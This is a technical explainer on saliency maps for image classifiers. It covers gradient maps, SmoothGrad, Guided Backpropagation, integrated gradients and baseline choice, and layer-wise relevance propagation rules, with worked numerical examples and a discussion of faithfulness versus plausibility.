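# Saliency maps for image classifiers: pixel attribution, region perturbation and prototype comparison

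## What a classifier computes and what a heatmap claims

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose millions of numerical weights come from training on labelled images, and they return a label without a reason. A saliency map, or heatmap, is an attempt to supply the reason as a picture. It has the size of the input, and each pixel's colour shows the importance that some method assigns to it. The number behind the colour is an attribution: the share of a pixel or region in the score of a class, or its influence on that score. (Vision researchers also use "saliency map" for a picture of where people's eyes land first in a scene, which involves no classifier.)

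Dozens of methods produce saliency maps, and the maps look alike even when they show different quantities. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on what the maps are for. Knowing which numbers inside the network a method uses clears up most of the confusion.

### From pixels to a class score

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* uses a photograph of a greyhound guarding a book as an example. If the photograph is scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, a classifier receives it as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A common design for such a classifier is the convolutional network. A standard example is the 50-layer version of ResNet, a family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015).

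Its first layer has 64 filters. Each filter is a small block of weights, 7 by 7 pixels by 3 colours, or 147 weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. The network then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation, until it has a grid of 112 by 112 results. After a rescaling step, each result goes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, *x*), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of filters would amount to one weighted sum of the pixels. The grid of activations that one filter produces for an image is its feature map.

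Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier ones. As the grid shrinks from 112 cells a side to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, the number of feature maps grows from 64 to 2,048. The features also shift from edges towards textures and parts of objects. The last convolutional layer represents the photograph as a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, and each cell lines up with a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

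The last steps discard position. ResNet averages each feature map over its 49 cells, which leaves 2,048 numbers, and computes a weighted sum of them for each of 1,000 classes. That sum is the logit, or class score: the network's raw output for one class. A function called softmax then converts the logits $S_k$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

A heatmap can depend on whether it explains a class's logit or its probability. Suppose there are only three classes, with logits of 5 for "greyhound", 3 for "whippet" and 1 for "book". The greyhound's probability is then 87 per cent. If the whippet's logit drops to 1, the greyhound's probability rises to 96 per cent, although its own logit has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the logit because a class's probability can rise just because the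 scores of other classes fall. Elisha and colleagues prefer probabilities when they grade heatmaps, because probabilities have fixed bounds and are closer to what the user receives. Both choices are defensible, but a pixel that counts against "whippet" can affect the greyhound's probability without affecting its logit.

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which don't use a shrinking grid. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector called a token. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 by 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The network adds a "class token", from which it computes the logits at the end. In each layer, an operation called self-attention mixes information among all the tokens. One can still arrange the patch tokens in a 14 by 14 map, but from the first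 layer onwards any token can carry information from anywhere in the image.

### Gradient, receptive field and baseline

The gradient of the greyhound logit is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each of the 150,528 input numbers. Each derivative is the rate at which the logit changes when one input rises and the others stay fixed. If it equals 0.02, raising that input by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.002. A single backward pass through the network, the same procedure used in training to adjust the weights, computes the whole list. Simonyan and colleagues start from the simplest case, a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, where the derivatives are the weights and are the same for every image. A deep network's score is far from a weighted sum, so its gradient gives only a linear approximation for images very close to the photograph. Stopping the backward pass early gives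 the derivatives with respect to the cells of a feature map.

A cell's receptive field is the set of all input pixels that can affect it. It grows from layer to layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the rule for its width: if a cell depends on $r_l$ neighbouring cells of layer $l$, and that layer uses filters of width $k_l$ that move $s_l$ steps at a time, then the cell depends on

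$$r_{l-1} = s_l \, r_l + (k_l - s_l)$$

cells of the layer before. ResNet's second step, for example, keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 window of the first feature maps. Since the first filters are 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, a cell after this step depends on 2 × 3 + (7 − 2) = 11 pixels in each direction. By the last convolutional layer of the 50-layer ResNet the figure is 483, more than twice the width of the image. Every one of the 49 cells can therefore respond to every pixel, including pixels at the opposite corner.

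Pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the cell more than those at the edge, because they reach it along more paths through the network. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measure influence by the partial derivative and prove, for simplified networks, that it falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. The width of the curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. This partly supports the practice of enlarging a 7 by 7 map to the size of the photograph and reading each cell as describing the pixels beneath it, but Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, conclude that this reading can mislead in deep networks.

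Many methods compare the photograph with a version from which something is missing. A convolutional network has no input that means "missing", since every pixel must hold some number, so someone has to choose an input or fill-in value to stand for absent information. This is called the baseline, and black is a popular choice. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses a medical example to show that the chosen value can have a meaning of its own: a blood sugar level of zero indicates a dying patient rather than a missing reading. In pictures, a method that multiplies by the distance from a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, even when they make up most of the object, as with a killer whale.

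Other fill-ins also have defects. A blurred baseline favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes smooth areas, and random noise may match the original at some pixels. Zhang and Günther add that a black square introduces sharp edges, which may be features of some class, and that modern networks cope well with blur, so blurring a region may not remove its information. With a vision transformer, one can leave out a region's tokens altogether, which comes closer to removing the region.

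### Five questions about one photograph

A heatmap of the greyhound may show any of five quantities. Sensitivity is how much the logit would change if a pixel changed slightly. Contribution is how much of the logit the method attributes to a pixel, often relative to a baseline. The effect of removal is how much covering or replacing a region lowers the score. Class activation is how strongly a region activates features tied to the class. Similarity is how closely a patch resembles a patch stored from the training images.

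A small invented network shows how much the answers can differ. Let *L* and *R* stand for how clearly the photograph shows the dog's left and right ears, from 0 for hidden to 1 for full view. Suppose one cell of the final grid, over the forehead, has the activation min(1, *L* + *R*), and the greyhound logit is ten times this activation. (ReLUs can compute this function, because min(1, *L* + *R*) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − *L* − *R*).) Both ears are in full view, so *L* + *R* is 2, the activation is 1 and the logit is 10.

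Dimming either ear slightly leaves the logit at 10, so the sensitivity to each ear is zero. Covering one ear completely also leaves it at 10, but covering both lowers it to 0, so the effect of removing an ear depends on what else is removed. Relative to a baseline with both ears hidden, the total contribution is 10, and a method that treats the ears alike assigns 5 to each. Class activation is high only in the forehead cell, so the enlarged map highlights the forehead, which contains no ear.

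Measuring similarity requires a different network that compares its cells with stored patches. In such a network, the dog's muzzle might appear bright on the map because it matches a stored muzzle almost perfectly, even if the match adds little to the logit. Each of these maps would correctly show its own quantity, but a reader who took it for "what the network used" would be misled in a different way.

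Most heatmaps concern the score of a single class, but people often want to know why the network chose one class over another. Elisha and colleagues separate the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur texture may distinguish the two breeds but be irrelevant to why the network prefers "dog" to "cat".

### Post-hoc and built-in explanations

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a finished model and plays no part in its predictions. A built-in explanation consists of quantities that the model uses to reach its prediction. Post-hoc methods include the input gradient; layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes credit for the logit backwards through the network; occlusion, which covers parts of the image; and LIME, which estimates the importance of superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels).

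*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is also post hoc. It works on existing convolutional networks without changing their architecture or retraining them, and it stores no prototypes. ProtoPNet, introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), is a network with a built-in explanation. It stores prototypes, which are feature vectors taken from patches of training images, and computes its logits from the similarity between these and the patches of a new image. Both methods compute a coarse map deep in the network and enlarge it to cover the image. For a 224 by 224 image, ProtoPNet's map is 7 by 7.

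| Method | Kind | Unit | Access it needs | What the heatmap shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Post hoc | Pixel | Gradients | How fast the logit changes with the pixel |
| LRP | Post hoc | Pixel | Weights and activations of all layers | Share of the logit credited to the pixel |
| Occlusion | Post hoc | Square patch of pixels | Outputs only | Change in the score when the patch is covered |
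| LIME | Post hoc | Superpixel | Outputs only | Estimated effect of the superpixel's presence on the score |
| Grad-CAM | Post hoc | Grid cell | Feature maps and gradients | How strongly the cell activates features tied to the class |
| ProtoPNet | Built-in | Grid cell, compared with a stored training patch | Special architecture and its own training | How closely the patch resembles the stored one |

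Researchers more often sort the methods by technique, but the categories differ between papers. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) classifies Grad-CAM as gradient-based, while *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) puts it in a separate activation-based family. Both classifications fit how the method works, since Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight activations.

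Chen and colleagues argue that built-in explanations are better because post-hoc pictures do not explain how a network actually reaches its decisions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs proof, and that built-in explanations should face the same tests as all others. Their example is attention, the weighting of inputs inside many language models, which some researchers took for a ready-made explanation until others cast doubt on it.

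### Faithfulness and plausibility

Those tests concern faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects to see highlighted. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if a classifier recognises dogs by the lawn they usually stand on, a faithful heatmap highlights the grass, which looks wrong to a person. A heatmap that highlights the dog is plausible but hides the classifier's reliance on the lawn.

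The greyhound photograph shows how hard it is to separate a map's plausibility from its faithfulness to the network. In *Saliency Maps*, the gradient map for the label "greyhound" highlights the dog and some areas around the book. The Grad-CAM map highlights only the book, which the chapter says makes "no sense at all". That criticism is about plausibility. The map may misrepresent the network, or the network may have used the book, and inspecting the map more closely cannot show which. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation.

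A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and so would make better decisions, but the highlights would give them no information about how the system reached its answers.

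Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so critics can always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. The degree of faithfulness is still hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions.

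## Pixel sensitivity measured by gradients

A gradient map shows how fast a class score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Of the three derivatives for each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class *c*, and $x_{ijk}$ is the amount of colour *k* in the pixel at row *i* and column *j*. Because of the absolute value, a pixel that would raise the score when brightened looks the same on the map as one that would lower it. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) suggests why dropping the sign tends to make maps of photographs clearer. The derivatives are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background, so their sign depends on the colours and not on whether there is a ball.

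Simonyan and colleagues expected the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. This is a respectable result for a network trained only on labels, without boxes, and it means that gradient maps contain information about where objects are. It does not show that the maps are faithful, since the network may also have used the background.

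### Sensitivity and contribution

If a score is a weighted sum of two pixels, $S = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2$, its gradient is (2, 0.5), so it is four times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second. But in an image with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, the first pixel contributes only 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 of the total score of 0.6, and the second contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. For any weighted sum, the sensitivity to a pixel is its weight $w_i$, and the pixel's contribution is $w_i x_i$.

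The method called gradient times input carries this product over to deep networks:

$$A_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

These attributions add up to the score for a weighted sum without a constant term, but generally not for a deep network, because the gradient only approximates the network locally.

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values tends to give sharper maps, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. A boundary between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge on the map even where the gradient has none.

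### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues propose that this happens because the derivatives fluctuate with tiny changes to the image, though the network may really depend on those pixels. They changed a photograph in small steps into a copy that people could not tell apart from it, and plotted the derivatives for one pixel at each step. The derivatives varied widely, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly. Networks built from ReLUs are prone to this because a derivative can jump whenever a ReLU switches on or off, and training optimizes for correct labels rather than smooth gradients.

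Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_t), \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

*SmoothGrad* (2017) recommends adding noise with a standard deviation σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and found little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in the saliency map to copies whose pixel values fall outside the valid range. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) keeps the copies' pixel values within that range.

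Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that SmoothGrad's average, if the derivatives keep their signs, estimates the exact gradient of a different function, the network's score averaged over noisy versions of the image. Taking absolute values before averaging breaks this identity. The map is therefore steadier partly because it describes a smoothed network, not quite the one in use. Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by eye on 200 images and found its maps more coherent than raw gradients, which supports only its plausibility.

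### Guided Backpropagation

Guided Backpropagation produces still sharper pictures by changing the backward pass. Normally, a ReLU passes on the derivative it receives from the layer above if its own input was positive when the network classified the image, and passes on zero otherwise. Guided Backpropagation also replaces negative derivatives with zero. An older method, DeconvNet, applies only this second rule. The table shows four ReLUs with invented values.

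| Input to the ReLU | Derivative from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) analyses what Guided Backpropagation computes in place of the derivative of the class score, beginning with a small convolutional network whose weights are random. Each image patch activates the ReLUs of the filters that resemble it at least slightly. The ordinary gradient adds up these filters with random weights, about half of them negative, which produces noise. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so the random differences between the filters average out and their shared resemblance to the patch remains. Nie and colleagues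 prove that, with enough filters, the map approximates the input image, whichever class is chosen.

In a trained network the reconstruction is only partial, because the filters do not respond to some patches, such as those without edges. This removes much of the background and makes the picture look like a good explanation. But the filtering is nearly the same for every class. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly, so that VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. They also computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images, and the gradient maps again differed much more than the Guided Backpropagation maps. Guided Backpropagation therefore does little to explain why a network chose one label over another. Its maps also stay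 much the same when researchers replace the trained weights with random ones.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A feature can matter even though the score has stopped responding to it. This problem, called saturation, remains after averaging over slight noise or altering the backward pass. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both give *x* no importance, although setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The same happened with the dog, where either ear was enough for the full score. SmoothGrad would help only if the noise were strong enough to bring some samples below *x* = 1, where the function still has a slope.

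Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add up gradients along a whole path. They start from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, and fade in the photograph along a straight line. The integrated gradient of pixel *i* is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its integral is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output.

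The match is no accident. By the chain rule, the rate at which the score changes along the path is the sum over all pixels of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the derivative. Integrating that rate gives the total change, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

This property is called completeness. In practice, one approximates the integral with an average over points on the path, and completeness provides a way to check the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the true difference, and they advise using more points if the error is larger. With a single point, at the photograph itself, and a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

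Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the pixels. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so it receives all the credit. If $x_1$ rises first and then $x_2$, the score changes only while $x_2$ rises, so $x_2$ receives all the credit. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley–Shubik method from economics does, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

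They justify the straight line by arguing that no other single path always gives equal credit to inputs that play identical roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it supplies new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. Such proofs don't establish whether a user needs a method with those properties.

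### Black pixels and the baseline

A black baseline gives black pixels no credit because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero there. For a black ball on a white background, with black coded as 0, the factor is 0 − 0 = 0 at every pixel of the ball, however large the gradients are. The white background then receives all the credit for "ball", even though the attributions still sum to the correct total. A white baseline would instead give the white background no credit.

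Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black image as the baseline for photographs because it contains no objects and because the networks they used gave it a score near zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) adds that an all-zero baseline makes sense because, in a network whose neurons add no constants, it gives every class a score of exactly zero.

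The obvious alternatives to a black baseline bring in other assumptions. One is to give each baseline pixel the colour furthest from that of the same pixel in the photograph, so that no pixel is denied credit for matching the baseline. But Tan (2022) objects in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* that this baseline contains the outline of the object, which a baseline should not. Random noise leaves few pixels without credit, but *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that it is unlike anything in the training data.

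### Adding a constant to every image

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this dependence into a test. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of white handwritten digits on black, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0, and built a second network to match. Each first-layer neuron computes $w \cdot x + b$. If one adds a constant image *m* to the input and changes the neuron's constant to $b - w \cdot m$, the result is the same as before:

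$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b$$

The two networks therefore have the same outputs and gradients for corresponding images. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should also produce the same heatmap for both networks.

The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. (The chapter *Saliency Maps* wrongly lists the plain gradient among the failures.) Gradient times input failed because it multiplies the same gradient by *x* + *m* instead of *x*. Integrated gradients failed with an all-zero baseline but passed with a baseline set to the darkest value in the data. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method it averaged.

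A constant image can also contain a pattern. Kindermans and colleagues calculated one from a drawing of a cat so that multiplying the shifted digit by the gradient would reproduce the drawing. They limited its strength to keep the digit visible. The cat then appeared in the heatmaps of gradient times input and of integrated gradients with either baseline, as if it were the reason the classifier recognised a digit.

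The reply is that the experiment shifted the images but not the baseline. Zero means black in the first coding and white in the second, so the two maps compare the digit with opposite backgrounds. When Tan added the same constant to the baseline as to the images, the original map came back. Tan reports that it did not come back for a cross-shaped shift, and concludes that the shifted network has to count as a new one. That is hard to reconcile with the algebra above, which holds for any pattern. If image and baseline both shift by *m*, their difference stays the same and the two paths run through corresponding images with equal gradients. A mismatch would arise if the network's constants did not cancel the cross exactly, as in a convolutional layer, where a filter has one constant for all positions.

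*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) supports the reply with a different argument. It finds that, for networks whose output stays the same under some transformation of the input, attributions reliably follow the transformation only if the baseline is unaffected by it. So the constant-shift test mainly shows the effect of the choice of baseline. The test still matters in practice, because someone who does not know how a network's inputs were coded can easily choose the wrong baseline. A cat on a digit is easy to spot, but Kindermans and colleagues worry more about sound and text, where nobody could see the error.

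### Recent baselines and paths

Researchers still disagree about what makes a baseline neutral. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) places it on the decision boundary, where the network favours neither of the competing classes. Tan similarly proposes an input whose class probabilities are as even as possible. When Tan tested this baseline by deleting highly rated pixels, it beat a black baseline on a simple digit classifier but did marginally worse than random noise on an 18-layer ResNet. The test filled the deleted pixels with Tan's own baseline, which may have favoured it. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that neutral scores are not enough, because someone can doctor a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero, and traces of the doctoring may then appear in the heatmap.

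Another approach uses many baselines. Expected gradients, which Sarpong and Commey describe, averages over baselines drawn from the training images. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) takes them from the line between the original baseline and the photograph. Its attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the average score at the sampled baselines, so they no longer satisfy completeness in the original sense.

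Other work changes the path:

- *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) goes from a blurred photograph to the sharp one, which removes the need for a separate baseline.
- *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the network in order to reduce noise outside the object.
- *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) brings in the dominant structure of the image first and the detail later, and reports cleaner maps at almost no extra cost.

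*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also replaces the straight-line path. It notes that changing the path preserves completeness but may give unequal credit to inputs with identical roles.

Integrated gradients is still in use, often in its original form. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains vision models through the concepts they detect, applies it with an all-black baseline and 50 to 300 steps. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad remain standard points of comparison. Software libraries still include Guided Backpropagation, but Sarpong and Commey conclude that it is too insensitive to the network's weights to support, by itself, strong claims about how a particular model reasons. They ask anyone who publishes an attribution map to state the assumptions behind it, which for integrated gradients include the baseline and the path.

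## Pixel contribution measured by layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a class score among the pixels by working backwards through the network. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. LRP starts with the score as the total relevance and distributes each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, until all of it has reached the pixels. A pixel with positive relevance counts as evidence for the class, and one with negative relevance as evidence against it. Unlike integrated gradients, LRP needs no baseline image.

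*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares LRP with a gradient map on a photograph of a scooter. The LRP map highlights the scooter, while the gradient map highlights parts of the empty street, because drawing something like a motorbike there would raise the score. The rule for dividing relevance determines how much of that improvement comes from LRP in general and how much from one particular way of doing it.

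### Conservation

Suppose every neuron *j* in a layer already has a relevance $R_j$. It sends a message $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ to each neuron *i* that feeds it, and the messages must satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives, and it passes all of this relevance on. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer. Since the procedure starts with the logit at the output, the pixels' relevances add up to the logit. This property, called conservation, resembles the completeness of integrated gradients.

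Bach and colleagues point out that conservation alone does not determine how relevance should be divided among the inputs. If a score is the sum of two contributions, 5 and −3, dividing the total of 2 in proportion to their absolute sizes gives 1.25 and 0.75. This conserves relevance, but the second input now seems to support the class when it counts against it. Under this rule, no input could have relevance of the opposite sign to the score. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, so the choice of rule needs some other justification.

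### The basic rule and a two-pixel network

The most obvious rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed when the network classified the image. If neuron *i* has activation $a_i$ and its connection to neuron *j* has weight $w_{ij}$, the contribution is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$. The sum of these contributions, plus the neuron's constant $b_j$, is $z_j$. The basic rule is

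$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

If the bias $b_j$ is not zero, it receives a fraction $b_j / z_j$ of neuron $j$'s relevance, so the sum of the pixels' relevance scores can differ from the logit unless one counts the biases as extra inputs.

A network with two pixels shows the rule at work. Let $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, and let two hidden neurons compute

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2) = 1$$

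The score is $h_1 - h_2 = 2$. In the first backward step, $h_1$ receives a relevance of 3 and $h_2$ receives −1. The relevance of $h_1$ is split between the pixels in the ratio 1 to 2, so $x_1$ receives 1 and $x_2$ receives 2. The pixels contributed 2 and −1 to $h_2$, so its relevance of −1 becomes −2 for $x_1$ and +1 for $x_2$. The total relevance is −1 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, and these add up to the score of 2, as they should.

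Gradient times input gives the same numbers: the derivatives are −1 and 1.5, and multiplying them by the pixel values gives −1 and 3. The agreement holds for any network made of ReLUs, weighted sums and max-pooling (steps that keep the largest of several values). Under the basic rule, a neuron's relevance is

$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{R_j}{z_j}$$

and for active ReLUs the ratio $R_j / z_j$ is the derivative of the score with respect to neuron *j*. The sum is then just the chain rule. So the basic rule also inherits the noise of gradients in deep networks, and the clean scooter map must owe its clarity to a different rule.

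### The epsilon rule

The basic rule has a numerical problem as well. If a neuron's contributions are 100 and −99.9, they sum to 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into messages of 1,000 and −999. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

With ε = 0.1, the messages shrink to 500 and −499.5, which add up to only 0.5 because ε absorbs the other half of the relevance. A very large ε would absorb almost all of it.

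In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) measured how unstable the basic rule is in VGG-16. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the rule's map by 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 per cent for the other rules they tested.

### The alpha-beta and z-plus rules

Another way to prevent such near-cancellations is to divide the positive and negative contributions separately. If $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts, the alpha-beta rule is

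$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, the output neuron of the two-pixel network gives 4 units of relevance to $h_1$ and −2 to $h_2$. Relevance is conserved only when a neuron has both positive and negative inputs. Both inputs of $h_1$ are positive, so the formula as written would send 8 units to the pixels instead of 4.

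Samek and colleagues recommend these values for sharp heatmaps that also show evidence against the class. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the same values worked well on CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, but that α = 1 and β = 0 were more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

With α = 1 and β = 0, negative contributions drop out altogether. This is the z-plus rule, also known as Excitation Backprop. For activations that are never negative, it reads

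$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^+} R_j$$

In the two-pixel network, $h_2$ lowers the score, so it receives no relevance. The full relevance of 2 goes to $h_1$ and is split 1 to 2 between the pixels, giving about 0.67 for $x_1$ and 1.33 for $x_2$. The sum is again 2, but $x_1$ now counts as evidence for the class instead of against it.

We cannot use conservation to choose between the two answers. The basic rule gives $x_1$ negative relevance because that pixel adds 1 to $h_1$ but 2 to $h_2$. The z-plus rule ignores the pixel's effect on $h_2$. Removing the pixel gives a third answer, zero contribution, because setting $x_1 = 0$ lowers $h_1$ to 2 and $h_2$ to 0 but leaves the score at 2.

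### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition attempts to derive the rules from a principle. A Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus, for each input, the derivative at that point times the input's distance from it. If the reference point is a root point, where the function is zero, these products divide the function's value among the inputs. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) describes a good root point as an image with the object removed but everything else, such as the trees and sky, still there. Finding one for a whole network takes a lot of computation, so the method applies the expansion to one neuron at a time.

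Samek and colleagues show how this leads to the z-plus rule. To find a neuron's root point, they lower all the inputs with positive weights by the same proportion until the neuron's activation just reaches zero. For $h_2$, they lower $x_1$ from 1 to 0.5, where 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Only $x_1$ has changed, so it receives all the credit, 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, which is the neuron's full activation. The argument also assumes that each neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, which is only approximately true in lower layers.

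*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) objects that a root point has to lie in the same linear region as the input, because the approximation error is unbounded outside it. The gradient is constant within that region, so the derivation can improve on gradient times input only through the choice of distance between the input and the root point.

Gibaru and Nyiri give the basic, alpha-beta and z-plus rules a different foundation by showing that they all solve the same optimization problem. Each rule finds, among all the ways of passing relevance back without loss, the one closest to a reference flow. The rules differ only in this reference, which is built from the contributions in the forward pass. This confines the arbitrary choice to the reference but gives users no way to decide which reference to prefer.

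### Different rules at different depths

Early work applied one rule to the whole network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes a gradual shift to a composite approach, which uses different rules for different layers. The fully connected layers near the output use the basic or epsilon rule, which retains evidence for and against the class. The convolutional layers use an alpha-beta rule, which suppresses noise. The layer nearest the pixels often uses a different rule, such as the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs.

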